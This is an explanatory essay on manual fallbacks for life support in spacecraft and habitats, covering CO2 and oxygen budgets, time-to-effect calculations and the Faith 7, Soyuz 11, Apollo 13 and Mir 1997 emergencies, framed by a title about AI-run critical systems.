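# Manual fallbacks for life support in spacecraft, submarines and sealed habitats, and what they imply for AI-run critical systems

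## How life support fails and what a manual fallback is

Life support is the equipment that keeps people alive in closed spaces such as spacecraft, submarines and sealed research habitats. It supplies oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and keeps pressure, temperature and water within survivable limits. Much of this equipment runs automatically. A manual fallback is a way for people on the spot to keep a vital function going after the automatic control has failed or someone has switched it off. Fallbacks add weight, cost money and require training, and engineers disagree about how many a vehicle needs. A similar disagreement is arising on the ground as artificial intelligence takes over critical systems that people may no longer be able to run by hand.

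Whether a fallback can save anyone depends first on time, and the time depends on what people breathe.

### What a person needs, and what supplies it

An average person takes in about 0.84 kg of oxygen and breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day, according to a NASA table that Lunarpedia's *Needs and Effluents* reproduces. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*, a technical brief on spacecraft air, gives 0.82 kg and 1.04 kg for a day that includes half an hour of hard exercise. The rates vary widely with activity. *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions* (Ewert, Downs and Keener, 2021) reproduces a profile for an 82 kg astronaut, whose carbon dioxide output is 0.46 grams a minute asleep, 0.72 in ordinary waking hours and about 5 during aerobic exercise. A crew can therefore gain time after a failure by resting, except for the people who have to find and repair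 the fault.

Space stations make oxygen mainly by electrolysis. An electric current splits water into oxygen, which goes into the cabin, and hydrogen, which must be kept out. A little under a kilogram of water yields one person's oxygen for a day. The hydrogen makes the device delicate. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership records that after the generator on the International Space Station malfunctioned, a redesign changed the cell stack and its enclosing dome, replaced the hydrogen sensors and added a nitrogen purge.

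A scrubber removes carbon dioxide from the air. The American scrubber on the station, the Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly, passes air first through a desiccant, which dries it, and then through zeolite, a porous crystal of silicon, aluminium and oxygen that traps carbon dioxide. On the way out, the air picks up moisture from a second desiccant bed, so the cabin keeps its water. Meanwhile, valves open a second zeolite bed to the vacuum of space and a heater drives out the trapped gas. When the first zeolite bed is full, the two swap roles. The Russian scrubber, Vozdukh, also heats its saturated beds and vents the gas to space.

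The American machine consumes only electricity, which suits a station that depends on deliveries from Earth. But it needs a blower, heaters, valves and a controller to coordinate them, and all of these can break. *ISS ECLS System Overview of Events 2023* (Robinson, Balistreri and colleagues, 2024) lists significant events from a single year that involved the beds, a heater controller, the blower and the valves.

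Lithium hydroxide removes carbon dioxide without any cycle. Cabin air flows through a canister, where the lithium hydroxide reacts with carbon dioxide to form solid lithium carbonate and water (2LiOH + CO₂ → Li₂CO₃ + H₂O). The used canister is then discarded. NASA rates the method as simple and highly reliable, and the station keeps it as a backup. Its drawback is mass, since by the proportions of the reaction each kilogram of carbon dioxide uses up at least 1.09 kg of lithium hydroxide, so every person needs more than a kilogram a day. Something, normally a fan, must also push air through the canister.

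An oxygen candle is a canister of solid salt, usually sodium chlorate or lithium perchlorate, that breaks down when hot and releases oxygen. A crew member sets off an igniter, and the reaction then spreads through the block on its own heat, without a computer. Some designs include a little iron powder, which burns to help keep the reaction going. Pure sodium chlorate releases about 45% of its mass as oxygen, so one person needs nearly 1.9 kg of it a day. The heat also makes candles hazardous. One caught fire on the Russian station Mir in 1997, as the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan recounts in *Aerospace America*. Candles also don't remove carbon dioxide, which is usually the more urgent problem.

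### The time to effect

The time to effect is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nobody acts. For carbon dioxide it is a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose the scrubber stops while the fans keep running, so that the air stays mixed. Then

T = V × Δc ÷ (n × q)

where V is the volume of air, Δc the rise in concentration that the crew can accept, n the number of people and q the volume of carbon dioxide that each of them breathes out in a day. One kilogram of the gas fills about 0.55 cubic metres at room temperature and sea-level pressure.

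Four people in 100 cubic metres of air produce 2.2 cubic metres of carbon dioxide a day, which raises its concentration by 2.2 percentage points a day. At that rate, it goes from 0.3% to 2% in about 18 hours.

The same calculation gives very different results for other cabins. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) puts the volume of NASA's Orion capsule at about 2% of the space station's, or roughly 17 cubic metres.

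| Cabin, scrubber off and fans on | People | Rise per day | Time from 0.3% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule the size of Orion, 17 m³ | 4 | 13 points | about 3 hours |
| Small habitat, 100 m³ | 4 | 2.2 points | about 18 hours |
| Space station, 900 m³ | 7 | 0.43 points | about 4 days |

The station's air volume is a rough figure, since NASA lists 1,005 cubic metres of pressurised volume but only 388 of habitable volume, with equipment filling much of the rest. Even with 388 cubic metres of air, seven people would have more than a day and a half. Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew* reports that a fault in a fan motor controller shut down one American scrubber while its twin was already out of service, which left the station with no means of removing carbon dioxide for a while. That margin explains why the report calls the week's troubles "not overly serious".

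The time available depends heavily on the starting concentration of CO2 and the ceiling chosen. Concentrations between 0.3% and 0.7% are ordinary aboard spacecraft, according to NASA, and starting at 0.7% would cut the 18 hours to 14. The 2% ceiling matches the exposure limits for Gateway, a station that NASA designed for lunar orbit. McCray and Sturtz (2025), in *Using CFD to Predict Inspired CO2 and O2 after Ventilation Shutoff*, give those limits as partial pressures, meaning the share of the total air pressure that comes from one gas. The limits allow no exposure above 15 mmHg (about 2% at sea level), only one hour between 10 and 15 mmHg, and four hours between 6.8 and 10. Four people in 100 cubic metres would exceed the four-hour limit after about ten and a half hours, well before the air reached 2%.

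None of these thresholds marks the point of death. Carbon dioxide on Apollo 13 reached 14.9 mmHg, and the crew survived. As the level rises, a crew can expect headache, fatigue and shortness of breath, and NASA's everyday limit of 3 mmHg is meant largely to prevent the headaches. NASA's brief also cites three studies that found no clear loss of decision-making or cognition at the levels normally held in spacecraft and submarines. That is mildly reassuring about a crew's ability to diagnose a fault in the first hours, but it is weak evidence about the last hours, when the crew is breathing several times as much carbon dioxide.

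Oxygen runs down more slowly. Four people in 100 cubic metres of ordinary air lower the oxygen concentration by about 2.5 percentage points a day, so oxygen would fall to the Gateway minimum of 127 mmHg after about 40 hours.

The formula assumes mixed air, but without fans the air does not mix. In weightlessness warm breath does not rise, so it stays near the face. A simulation in Occupational Health & Safety's *Orbital Intervention* (2004) switched off the fan in a crew sleeping compartment. Within ten minutes, carbon dioxide near the sleeper's face had climbed from 3 mmHg to between 4.4 and 5.3, and one pocket had reached 9.3. McCray and Sturtz ran a longer simulation for HALO, a Gateway module, with one motionless person breathing near a wall. The inhaled level reached 10 mmHg after two hours, far above the cabin average. The limits then allow one hour of exposure, which made the time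 to effect three hours. A second person nearby cut it to 2.4. The results depend on how the modeller represents a person. An earlier version treated the mouth as a small sphere breathing in every direction and put the crew over the limit within 40 seconds, which McCray and Sturtz reject as unrealistic. Their own figure is probably cautious too, since real people move and stir the air.

A hull breach runs on a different clock. Air escapes in proportion to the pressure that remains, so the pressure falls along an exponential curve. The station's crew works out the reserve time as

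T = (P ÷ r) × ln(P ÷ P_min)

where P is the present pressure, r the rate at which it is falling and P_min a floor of 490 mmHg, below which some key equipment stops working. In a cabin at 760 mmHg, a loss of 1 mmHg a minute leaves about five and a half hours. A loss of 10 mmHg a minute leaves 33 minutes. For the same hole, the time shrinks with the volume of the cabin: a bleed-down that would take 6.5 hours on the station would take less than ten minutes on Orion, by Tobias and McMillan's comparison. It also shrinks with the area of the hole, so an opening ten times as large would leave Orion's crew less than a minute.

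### When a fallback is useful

A manual fallback works only if detection, diagnosis and action together take less than the time to effect. Any one of the three can use up all of that time, so designers who count only the action will overestimate what a crew can do.

Sensors at fixed points can fail to detect a pocket of bad air elsewhere in the cabin. O'Callaghan describes an astronaut on a 1998 flight who floated into a corner to fetch a bag and became lightheaded and sick because carbon dioxide had collected there.

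Searching for a leak can shorten the time left to find it. When the station leaks, the crew closes hatches one by one to find the leaking module. Each closed hatch leaves less air feeding the leak, so the pressure falls faster. The crew therefore recalculates the reserve time after every step, using a hand-held pressure gauge, a watch and a printed chart. The onboard computers do the same calculation, but the crew may not be able to reach a working screen in an emergency. If the reserve time drops to ten minutes, the crew stops searching and retreats behind a hatch they know will hold. Planners set aside those ten minutes in advance as the allowance for action.

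The station's American segment uses ammonia for cooling, and a leak into the cabin could kill. Crews therefore learn to assume that any toxic-atmosphere alarm is ammonia unless a colleague has explained it, and to put on masks, leave the segment and close the hatches. Planners cut out most of the diagnosis so that crews can act faster, and they accept some false alarms as a result.

Some failures happen too fast for any human response. Bayt (2024), in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*, uses the term "blackout zones" for the parts of a flight when a software fault would leave no time to respond. Designers have to prevent these failures or provide an automatic backup, because a manual switch would be useless. The carbon dioxide figures describe a slower failure, which gives people hours or days to respond. They can do a great deal in that time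 if they have the means.

### From override to escape

What they have falls into five kinds, roughly in order of how far each departs from normal operation.

An override is a command that lets a person cancel or replace a decision made by the automatic control. NASA's rules for deep-space craft require one at the system level wherever switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. An override is quick and inexpensive, and it works well when the software is running but making wrong decisions. But the command usually passes through the same computers as the automatic control, so it is of little use when they have stopped.

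A direct switch or hand valve bypasses the software. According to Tobias and McMillan, the station's emergency plans require the crew to be able to respond without onboard computers, using printed procedures and checking the physical positions of valves. Manual control suits simple tasks such as shutting a vent or starting a fan, but it is less practical for a regenerating scrubber because someone would have to operate its valves and heaters in the right sequence, day and night, for as long as the controller was down.

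Some manual fallbacks replace the machine with stored chemicals, mainly lithium hydroxide and oxygen candles, or with bottled gas. These work almost immediately but eventually run out. To support seven people for a week, a station would need at least 53 kg of lithium hydroxide and about 91 kg of sodium chlorate for the candles, not counting the canisters.

Repair restores the machine, while improvisation makes a new one from whatever is aboard, as the Apollo 13 crew did when they adapted square cartridges to a system built for round ones. Both need spare parts, tools and knowledge, and both are slow. The station's week of scrubber trouble took dozens of hours of work, which is feasible when a crew has four days but not when it has ten minutes.

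Escape gives up the function altogether and moves the people.

Stored chemicals also illustrate dissimilar redundancy, the use of a backup that works on a different principle from the main system so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. A second scrubber of the same design protects against a worn bearing in the first, but it may not protect against a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables every copy at once. Bayt describes the software version as the most insidious. Several computers running identical code meet the same unexpected condition and fail together or in quick succession. Engineers usually find a faulty unit by comparing outputs, but this doesn't work when no healthy unit remains for comparison. A restart may be the only cure, and it may take longer than the crew has. Backups that work on different principles can still share a weak point. Bayt's example is a set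 of dissimilar backups whose power cables all run through a single conduit, where one cut disables them all.

### Refuge, and what it means to stop

An outside refuge is a safe place that people can reach within the time to effect, such as a return capsule, the surface of the sea or the open air. Refuges differ in how far away they are, how long they can keep people alive and how independent they are of whatever has failed.

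People in a habitat on the ground can take refuge outside, where the air never runs out. The crew of a station in low orbit can shelter in docked spacecraft. *Cracks in the International Space Station are causing air leaks* (Newman, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 NASA ordered five astronauts into one of these craft because of a worsening leak in the Russian segment, and lifted the order an hour and a half later. NASA worried that a planned procedure might put more stress on the damaged area, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter*. The Russian space agency chose to take more measurements instead, and everyone went back to work. Keeping this kind of refuge usable takes effort. During a leak, the station's crew members check that the return craft is airtight before they search for the hole, and they never close a hatch between themselves and their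 own craft.

Astronauts flying to the Moon in Orion use their spacesuits as a refuge because they have no second craft to flee to. If the cabin leaks, the vehicle feeds in gas to hold a reduced pressure for up to an hour while the crew suits up, and the suits can then support them for up to six days on the way home. A refuge may also be only partly independent of the system it backs up. In the design for Haven-1, a small commercial station from the company Vast, the docked Dragon capsule removes the station's carbon dioxide. Dragon is also the crew's way home, so a fault in its scrubber would degrade both the station and the refuge.

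A crew can still run out of breathable air after returning to Earth. The Soviet capsule Soyuz 23 came down in a freezing lake in 1976. Its parachute filled with water and dragged it under, and the ventilation had to stay shut to keep water out. Rescuers found the two cosmonauts alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide.

A crew's distance from refuge affects what designers require of the rest of the system. Bayt's requirements call for a crewed system to keep its vital functions going without help from Earth, but they relax this for slow hazards while a return vehicle is present, because the crew can leave. This exception would not apply to a crew halfway to Mars.

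A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay stopped without harming anyone. A car can usually reach one by pulling onto the hard shoulder, where its passengers can wait or walk away without needing its engine or software. Some stopping places are dangerous, such as a level crossing, but the designer of a self-driving car can nearly always have it pull over and halt when it has a fault it cannot resolve. A carbon dioxide scrubber has no equivalent safe state, because the crew exhale a kilogram of carbon dioxide per person per day whether it runs or not, and the gas starts building up towards a dangerous level when the scrubber stops.

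Temporarily stopping part of the system can still be the right thing to do. When a fire alarm sounds on the space station, the software shuts down the fans and oxygen generators to starve the flames. Gateway's designers also planned to stop the fans in a fire, but HALO relies on airflow to a neighbouring module to remove its carbon dioxide. A crew that stayed in HALO after a fire would therefore have about three hours, or less with more people aboard, to restart the fans, put on masks or leave.

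## Faith 7, Soyuz 11 and Apollo 13

On three flights between 1963 and 1971, equipment that the crew depended on failed in space. Gordon Cooper, alone aboard the American capsule Faith 7, had several hours between the first fault and his return. The three men on Apollo 13 had about two hours to move into a second spacecraft, then took three and a half days to get home. The three aboard the Soviet capsule Soyuz 11 had less than a minute to respond, and they died. The time available explains much, but not all, of the difference in outcomes.

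### Faith 7

Faith 7 was the last flight of Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. When the programme began, nobody knew how well a pilot would function there, so engineers automated most of the work and treated the pilot as a backup. NASA's *Mercury Project Summary* (1963) describes how pilots took on more of the work over the six crewed flights.

The function Cooper lost, attitude control, keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way. A Mercury capsule left orbit by firing retrorockets, small rockets that slowed it down. During the firing, it had to fly blunt end first, with its narrow end tilted 34 degrees below the horizontal. If the angle was wrong, the capsule could miss its landing area or fail to come down properly.

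The automatic system had four settings. One turned the capsule to a commanded attitude, and another held it within a degree while the retrorockets fired. A third kept it within about 8 degrees in orbit, which saved fuel on a long flight. The fourth started a slow roll for re-entry and damped the capsule's swinging as it met the air.

Mercury also had three manual modes, which the pilot worked with a single hand controller. In fly-by-wire, moving the stick a quarter of the way fired thrusters with one pound of thrust, and moving it three-quarters of the way fired 24-pound ones. The manual proportional mode lagged noticeably behind the stick. The third mode, rate command, worked very well for re-entry but used a lot of fuel, and NASA removed it before Cooper's flight.

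The pilots earned their larger role partly by saving fuel. A capsule had to turn around after reaching orbit, and on John Glenn's flight in 1962 the automatic system used 2.6 kg of fuel to do it. The next three pilots turned by hand and used 0.7, 0.14 and 0.09 kg. NASA still planned to rely on the automatic system when firing the retrorockets, since it could hold the capsule's angle more precisely, but it did this alone on only one of the four orbital flights. On Scott Carpenter's flight, a faulty horizon scanner misread the capsule's pitch by about 20 degrees, so Carpenter took over and landed some 400 km beyond the target.

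NASA concluded that only one of the four orbital flights would have gone normally without a pilot, and that Faith 7 would not have re-entered successfully. The agency was assessing its own astronauts, and the comparison favours them somewhat because Mercury's designers were counting on a pilot to back up the automatic system. They might have given an empty capsule more automatic backups. Even so, the failures were real, and the pilots dealt with them.

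Cooper's flight went smoothly for 18 of its 22 orbits. On the 19th, a fault falsely signalled that re-entry had begun and put the automatic system into its re-entry setting. Two orbits later a short circuit disabled the system, according to NASA's *Cooper's Faith 7 Mission Closes Out Project Mercury*. Time's *Great Gordo* places this failure on the last orbit and traces it to the inverters, which turn battery power into the alternating current that the autopilot needed. One of the three inverters failed, another would not start, and Cooper needed the third to cool the cabin. Carbon dioxide was also building up in the cabin and in Cooper's suit.

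The instruments showing the capsule's attitude had also failed, but those showing how fast it was turning still worked. Cooper used the stars and clouds to line up the capsule during the last night pass and kept it close to the right angle until sunrise. He lined up one mark on the window with the horizon to get the 34-degree tilt, and another with known stars to get the heading. Glenn, aboard the ship *Coastal Sentry*, went through the checklist with Cooper by radio and counted down to the firing.

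The retrorockets burned for 22 seconds. Cooper had to shade his eyes with one hand to read the dim instruments against the bright window, and steered with the other. For the first 19 seconds he kept the rate of turn within 2 degrees a second in pitch and roll. His largest error in pitch angle was 9 degrees, and it came late in the burn, when it did little harm. The panel lights that should have shown the rockets firing stayed dark, but Cooper could feel them, and Glenn confirmed from the capsule's radio signals that the rockets had fired.

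Re-entry was rougher. Cooper did not like how fly-by-wire was behaving, so he used both remaining manual modes at once. About 90 seconds before peak deceleration, he accidentally fired one of the large thrusters, which made the capsule swing more. At the peak, the force briefly pulled his arm off the controller, but he kept the swinging under control, released the parachutes by hand and came down less than 8 km from the recovery ship.

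Several things besides Cooper's skill made this possible. The manual modes still worked after the automatic system lost power, and he could use the window as a reference without electricity. He had practised manual retrofire on the ground, though he had not tried this combination of window and instruments since much earlier in his training. Engineers at Cape Canaveral reproduced the fault in a training capsule to check their diagnosis, then worked out how to bring him down on battery power if the last inverter failed.

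Flying by hand got Cooper back to the open air before the carbon dioxide became dangerous, but it removed none of the gas. Faith 7 is therefore good evidence that a trained pilot can replace an autopilot for a short, well-understood task. It is much weaker evidence that a person could replace a life-support system, which has to run for as long as the crew stays aboard.

### Soyuz 11

Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev had just spent a record 23 days in space, most of them aboard Salyut, the first space station. They had no pressure suits. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet design bureau, had given up suits before the Voskhod flight of 1964, and three suited men would not have fitted into the Soyuz descent module. In his memoir *Rockets and People*, Chertok (2011), a senior engineer at the bureau, recalls that no crewed Soviet spacecraft had ever had trouble holding pressure,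 and that demands to bring suits back had faded.

Ilya Lavrov, who designed the environmental control system, had argued for at least carrying oxygen masks, but he did not persuade Korolev. According to Wade's *Soyuz 11 failure investigation* (2017), Lavrov thought masks would give a crew two or three minutes to act after a loss of pressure.

Before the crew left the station, a warning light indicated that a hatch was open. They closed the hatch again, but the light stayed on until Dobrovolsky put a piece of tape under the sensor. They then let some air out of the compartment on the other side, and their own pressure held. The hatch was sound, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-11 crew lost at landing*, but the alarm may have influenced where they looked for a leak a few hours later.

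On 30 June 1971, after the braking burn, the Soyuz 11 descent module separated from the rest of the spacecraft at an altitude of about 150 km. As it separated, a ventilation valve opened and let the cabin air out into space. The valve was meant to let in fresh air during the last few kilometres of the descent.

Accounts disagree about why the valve opened. NASA's *Decompression Incidents* (2021) attributes it to explosive charges that all fired at once instead of in sequence. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Soviet investigators reproduced the failure only when they combined the shock of separation with unlikely errors in the valve's assembly. Wade reports that two valves opened within 0.06 seconds, even though each needed its own electrical command, which would make this a common-mode failure.

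The cabin pressure started at 915 mmHg. In Wade's account it fell to 50 mmHg in 115 seconds, while Chertok recalls a report to the inquiry that gave 100 mmHg after 130 seconds. The crew seem to have noticed within seconds, since medical recordings show Dobrovolsky's pulse rising from about 80 to 114 and Volkov's from 120 to 180. At 50 seconds Patsayev's pulse had dropped to 42, a sign of oxygen starvation. RussianSpaceWeb estimates that all three lost consciousness 50 to 60 seconds after the valve opened. Their hearts had stopped by 110 seconds.

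The valve could be closed by hand. Engineers had allowed 20 seconds for the job, assuming a crew would need to do it only after landing in water, but cosmonauts had taken 30 to 40 seconds in water-recovery tests. Out of the 50 to 60 seconds of consciousness, that left the crew 10 to 30 seconds to notice the leak, find it, unbuckle and reach under Dobrovolsky's seat.

The search probably used up this time. Investigators believed that the crew checked the hatch first, then switched off radios and fans to hear where the air was escaping. Rescuers found their seat belts partly undone. According to NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age*, Patsayev tried to close the valve and failed.

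The time spent searching for the open valve mattered because the cabin was losing air so quickly. If the pressure fell exponentially, Wade's figures imply that the cabin lost half its air roughly every 27 seconds. A crew member who knew at once which valve had opened, and closed it in 30 to 40 seconds, would have kept the cabin at about 430 to 330 mmHg, roughly the air pressure at altitudes of 4,500 to 6,400 metres. That would have been dangerous, but the crew would have had some chance of surviving until landing, half an hour later. An indicator showing that the valve was open might have given them that chance, and NASA lists its absence among the contributing factors, along with the valve's position under the seat.

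Controllers on the ground could not help because they had no voice contact with the crew after the braking burn, and the descent module carried a recorder but no radio link to send its readings down. The automatic landing system worked normally, opening the parachute and firing the landing rockets on time, and the rescuers who opened the hatch expected to find the crew alive.

Soviet engineers then changed the spacecraft so that crews had less need to find a leak quickly. They added manual handles for the ventilation valves and a system that would flood the cabin with air during a leak. From then on, Soyuz crews wore lightweight pressure suits called Sokol for launch and re-entry. A crew in suits can survive a leak without finding it, and NASA judges that suits would have saved the crew of Soyuz 11.

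The suits' life-support equipment took up the third seat, so Soyuz flew with crews of two until designers made the suits smaller. Nearly a year passed before even an uncrewed Soyuz flew again to test the changes.

A suit also has to be closed before the emergency or very soon after it starts. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, its crew had suits, but several astronauts were not wearing their gloves and others had their visors up. They would have had about 40 seconds to put on the gloves and close the visors. Closed suits would not have saved them, because the break-up was not survivable, but the timing shows that protective equipment can also depend on quick manual action.

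### Apollo 13

In April 1970, about 56 hours into Apollo 13's flight to the Moon, one of the spacecraft's two main oxygen tanks failed and caused the other to leak. The tanks supplied the crew's breathing oxygen and fed the fuel cells, which made electricity and water, so one fault took away all three. NASA records that the crew and Mission Control had to separate false readings from real ones before they could be sure what they had lost.

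NASA's *Report of the Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970), from the board chaired by Edgar Cortright, called the accident nearly catastrophic and credited the crew's return to the outstanding performance of the crew, Mission Control and the teams that supported them. This partly supports the view that the return, as it is often described, was a triumph of human skill over failed machinery. But the crew also needed working equipment and supplies, and most of these came from the lunar module, the separate craft that was supposed to land two of the three astronauts on the Moon.

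The damaged oxygen system kept one fuel cell running for about two hours. The crew used parts of an existing checklist to power up the lunar module, finishing at about the time the fuel cell stopped. They then shut down the command module, the capsule that would have to carry them through the atmosphere.

The figures in NASA's *Apollo 13 Mission Report* (1970) show that the command module could not have brought the crew home without a second spacecraft, however skilled they were. After the accident it had about 3 kg of oxygen left in small tanks, enough for 32 hours at the crew's average rate of consumption, but landing was 87 hours away. Electricity was even scarcer. The module's batteries held 99 ampere-hours when the crew shut it down, and the final hours of the flight used 89, which would have left only 10 for the rest of the journey.

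The lunar module normally had to support its crew for 44 hours, but now it had to last for 83 with an extra person aboard. Water was the tightest supply, and the craft used it mainly to cool its equipment. More than half of the oxygen was left at the end. Using less electricity produced less heat, so less water was needed for cooling. The crew therefore switched off almost everything, which cut the current from 30 amperes to 12. They left on the radio, the warning system, the coolant pumps and the fans that moved air through the suit hoses.

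The crew had chosen this degraded mode. The cabin cooled to between 12 and 16 °C, and for about the last 16 hours it was too cold to sleep. When the crew left the lunar module, it still had enough water for another 18 hours of cooling and about a fifth of its battery energy. They had used some of its power to recharge the command module's batteries to 118 ampere-hours. Nobody had planned for a command module to be shut down so completely in flight, so people on the ground had to write new procedures for restarting it.

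The lunar module used lithium hydroxide cartridges to remove carbon dioxide. The first was rated for 41 person-hours, but the crew used it for 82. They then used a smaller one, the kind made for a moonwalker's backpack, for another 25. They got more use out of both by letting carbon dioxide reach 14.9 mmHg, just under an extended limit of 15. If the one remaining large cartridge had lasted as long as the first, it would have covered the three men for about 27 hours, but they still needed the lunar module for 47.

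The carbon dioxide readings were also uncertain. At one point in the transcript published by Spacelog, astronaut Fred Haise read about 12.5 on the cabin gauge while Mission Control read 6.6. Haise suspected a faulty gauge. A master alarm had just sounded, and he took it to mean that carbon dioxide was nearing its limit. The reported peak of 14.9 is also an instrument reading, so the true level may have been different.

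The command module had plenty of lithium hydroxide canisters, but they did not fit the lunar module's system. Engineers on the ground designed an adapter that used items the crew already had. The crew made two, each time covering one side of a canister with a plastic bag and taping a suit hose into one corner, so that the lunar module's fans pulled cabin air through the lithium hydroxide. After about 20 hours they added another canister to each, and the carbon dioxide reading stayed between 0.1 and 1.8 mmHg.

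Engineers had assembled and tested an adapter on the ground before the crew used theirs, and NASA's *Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Test* reports a chamber test that confirmed the method worked. The crew began using the adapter about a day and a half after the accident, when they still had a large lunar module cartridge in reserve. The method required spare canisters, bags meant for the moonwalkers' cooling garments, and power for the lunar module's fans.

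The crew also had to change course four times, using the lunar module's engines. The first burn put Apollo 13 on a free-return path, which would bring it around the Moon and back to Earth without another large burn. The second shortened the trip by about nine hours and moved the landing from the Indian Ocean to the South Pacific, where recovery ships were waiting.

| Burn | Hours into flight | Duration | Change in velocity | Steering during the burn |
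|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-return path | 61.5 | 34 s | 11.5 m/s | Primary guidance computer |
| Faster return | 79.5 | 264 s | 262 m/s | Primary guidance computer |
| Correction of entry angle | 105.3 | 14 s | 2.3 m/s | Crew in pitch and roll, backup guidance in yaw |
| Final correction | 137.7 | 22 s | 0.9 m/s | Crew in pitch and roll, backup guidance in yaw |

The burns the crew steered by hand supplied just over 1% of the total change in velocity. The crew turned the joined spacecraft to the right attitude by hand before the two large burns, but the computer then held it there. The command module's computer also guided the re-entry, which ended about a nautical mile from the target.

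The small burns still mattered, because guidance errors in the second burn had put the capsule's angle of entry into the atmosphere outside its limits, and the third burn corrected it. The crew had switched off the main guidance system to save power, so they lined up the spacecraft by sighting on the boundary between day and night on Earth. During the burn, Jim Lovell controlled roll, Haise controlled pitch, and Jack Swigert called out when to start and stop the engine. The crew had the main system running again before the last correction. Its steering needles pointed hard left, but the view outside and figures from the ground suggested that the spacecraft was facing the right way, and they flew that burn by hand too.

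The crew's flying was necessary, but it was a small part of the rescue and required much the same skills as Cooper's. Engineers on the ground, who had test equipment and more people, did much of the harder thinking. They could help because the radio worked and the lunar module kept the crew alive in the meantime. An equally able crew with no contact with Earth might have reached the lunar module and flown the burns, but it is much less clear that they could have devised a safe way to restart the command module while cold and short of sleep.

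Apollo 13's crew could take refuge in the lunar module because they still had it when the tank failed. The same accident would almost certainly have killed the crew of Apollo 8, which flew around the Moon in 1968 without a lunar module. Apollo 13's crew would have been in similar trouble if the tank had failed on the trip home from a successful landing, because they would already have discarded the module.

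## The Mir space station in 1997

Mir was a Russian space station, built module by module from 1986, that normally housed three people for months at a time. Unlike Apollo 13, it always had a three-seat Soyuz capsule attached that could take its crew home. In 1997 its crews went through a fire, a collision that punctured the hull, and repeated failures of the main computer and the oxygen generators. Nobody died, in large part thanks to people working by hand. But manual equipment also played a part in the year's two worst accidents. The fire started in an oxygen candle, and the collision happened while a cosmonaut was steering a cargo ship by remote control.

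### The fire

Mir's two Elektron units made enough oxygen by electrolysis for the usual three people. In February 1997 a new crew arrived before the old one had left, and six people shared the station for nearly three weeks. NASA's *25 Years Ago* (2022) explains that they made up the shortfall with oxygen candles, each of which supplied one person for a day. Candles were also the backup for the Elektrons, but that month the crew used them because the station was crowded.

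After dinner on 23 February (24 February in NASA's histories), flight engineer Aleksandr Lazutkin set off an oxygen candle in Kvant-1, a module at the rear of the station. The candle should have reacted slowly inside its housing, but it threw out sparks, molten metal and a flame up to a metre long. Dense smoke spread to the far ends of the station.

Russian specialists analysed the remains, and a panel of American and Russian experts reviewed their work. According to the Stafford Task Force–Utkin Advisory Expert Council Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999), the normal reaction had advanced no more than 18 mm, but scorch marks indicated that the fire started about 80 mm along the candle. The specialists suspected that a missing gasket had caused the oxygen to flow the wrong way, and that an organic contaminant had helped ignite the metal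 housing. NASA reports that investigators later concluded the contaminant was most likely a piece of latex work glove, though the fire had destroyed much of the evidence.

Accounts differ on how long the fire burned. Early reports, such as Windows to the Universe's *Small Fire Occurs on Mir Space Station* (1997), gave about 90 seconds. Guterl's *The Year in Science*, a review of 1997, gives 14 minutes and says that the extinguishers did little and the flames died out on their own. National Geographic also gives 14 minutes and attributes the shorter figure to Russian officials. Astronomy magazine (2017) gives 90 seconds but agrees that the fire burned itself out. The longer figure seems more likely, since the crew used three extinguishers and switched from foam to water partway through. In BBC Science Focus' *I survived the worst fire in space history*, Jerry Linenger, the NASA astronaut aboard,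 accuses Russian officials of playing the fire down to keep the programme going.

The emergency equipment worked badly. According to National Geographic, straps held some extinguishers to the walls so tightly that the crew could barely move them, and some masks failed. Linenger's first mask was slow to start, so he pulled it off and grabbed another. When the commander, Valeri Korzun, sprayed foam at the candle, it didn't stick. He switched to water, which turned to steam and thickened the smoke, as NASA's *Fire and Controversy* describes.

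Linenger recalls that the masks ran out of oxygen after 45 minutes to an hour, when the air was still smoky but just breathable. NASA credits the station's life support with clearing the smoke over the next few hours. Linenger disagrees. He thinks the steam condensed on the cold hull and took the soot with it, and he remembers the crew spending a day mopping up black water with old clothes.

The six people aboard needed two Soyuz capsules to leave, and the fire blocked the way to one of them. The three men assigned to that capsule could not escape while the fire burned. Astronomy points out that the other capsule was not quite ready to leave either, because the crew first had to print the re-entry instructions from the station's computer. Alexander Kaleri printed them for both capsules while Korzun fought the fire. If the fire had cut the power to the computer, even the people who could reach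 a capsule might have had to wait.

### Living on candles

Within two weeks, the three people who stayed aboard depended entirely on the candles. One Elektron failed in early March. The crew started the second, but it produced too much hydrogen, and controllers told them to shut it down. The crew went back to lighting candles, now three a day. Someone stood by with an extinguisher, and they kept the path to the Soyuz clear. By early April they had used about 70 candles.

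*Collision in Space*, a study of the human factors in the June accident, puts Mir's pressurised volume at about 380 cubic metres. With no source of oxygen, three people would have taken eight or nine days to lower the oxygen in that volume to the minimum NASA set for Gateway. The 70 candles gave them more than three weeks' supply. Without the candles, they would have had to find another source quickly or return to Earth.

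In April a coolant leak also shut down the Vozdukh scrubber, and the crew switched to lithium hydroxide canisters. A Progress cargo ship arrived on 8 April with more canisters and candles. A few days later the crew got one Elektron running by bypassing a clogged filter, and restarted Vozdukh after taking a leaky heat exchanger out of its cooling loop, according to *Mir-23 Mission Interviews* (1997), a NASA collection of interviews and briefings. The Elektron still could not make enough oxygen for three people, so they added bottled oxygen from the Progress.

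Crews had lit more than 2,500 oxygen candles aboard Mir, by NASA's count. At one fire per 2,500 candles, three people relying on candles alone could expect a fire about every two and a quarter years. Guterl mentions a similar but milder fire on Mir in 1994, which would double the rate. The Joint Commission noted that submarines had used more than 10,000 similar candles and called the Mir failure a random event, though another candle exploded aboard the British submarine HMS *Tireless* ten years later. One or two fires are too few to give a reliable rate, but the risk was clearly not negligible for a crew with no other oxygen.

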